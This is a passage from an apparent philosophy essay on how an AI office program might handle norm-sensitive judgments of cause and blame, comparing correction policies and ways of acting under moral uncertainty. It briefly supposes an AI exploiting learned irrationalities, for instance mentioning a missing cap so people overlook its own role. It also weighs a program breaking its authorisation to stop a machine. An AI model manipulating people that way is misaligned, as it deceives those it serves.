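Finally, a program has to learn about norm effects to remove them. Armstrong thinks it is more dangerous for an AI to learn people's irrationalities than their values, because it can then exploit people without giving them anything in return. A program that had learned that a missing cap makes people see Mark as more of a cause could also mention the cap to make them overlook its own part.

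### Correcting only some judgments

A more limited policy might avoid some of these losses. The most modest is to correct only the effects that people disown. The program would ignore the green cap but still consider the smoking ban. This removes the clearest errors without making anyone accept a theory of causation. However, it protects any prejudice that people are willing to defend. If most of the department approved of the rule against foreign-born staff, the program would go on treating a foreign-born employee as the main cause of the shortage. The designer could overrule the majority, but only by using a different standard.

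A designer could instead let norms influence the program's explanations and judgments of blame, but not its choice of actions. Carnap's method allows a similar division. Pinder notes that a physicist who uses the concept of temperature at work can still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. The office program would tell the receptionist that Smith caused the shortage, but would use only the causal model to decide whether to take a pen.

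But many actions are responses to blame. If the program has to decide whom to charge for replacement pens or whose access to the cupboard to suspend, it has to use its judgment of blame. It might be better to separate predicting what an act will lead to from responding to what someone has already done. Even then, as on the pragmatic view, the program would need norms to interpret an instruction such as "avoid causing harm".

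The program could also act cautiously when the two readings of "cause" disagree. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that taking a pen is worth 0.5 to the program and that the penalty for causing a shortage is 1. On the norm-sensitive reading, its permitted act scores only 0.19 as a cause because Smith is breaking a rule. On the corrected reading, the act counts fully, so it scores 1. If q is the program's confidence in the corrected reading, the expected penalty is

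q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.19 = 0.19 + 0.81q.

This exceeds 0.5 when q is more than about 0.38. Dale and Saad discuss several ways of acting under moral uncertainty, and the program's choice would depend on which one it used:

| Policy | When the program leaves the pen |
|---|---|
| Follow the more probable reading | q is above 0.5 |
| Minimise the expected penalty, less the value of the pen | q is above about 0.38 |
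| Avoid anything that either reading penalises by more than it is worth | Always |

The middle policy depends on a penalty of 1 meaning the same on both readings. Dale and Saad point out that such comparisons between moral theories are hard to justify.

Their own proposal is close to the most cautious policy. They would give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when a large share of its members agreed. In a toy example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a defender of moral duties and a defender of common sense, and vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing. For causal judgment, the members could hold different views about whether norms matter. If they disagreed about the last pens, the program would leave the pens alone or ask the receptionist, who could settle the matter in a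 few seconds.

This kind of caution depends on inaction being safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it often isn't in combat or highway driving, and it may not be in an ordinary factory either. Suppose a machine is about to fail and injure someone, and the program is not authorised to touch the controls. If the program does nothing, it is a cause of the injury on the corrected reading, because it could have prevented the harm. If it breaks the rules and stops the machine, and the sudden halt hurts another worker, it is the cause on the norm-sensitive reading. Neither choice is cautious on both readings, and the program may not have time to ask anyone.
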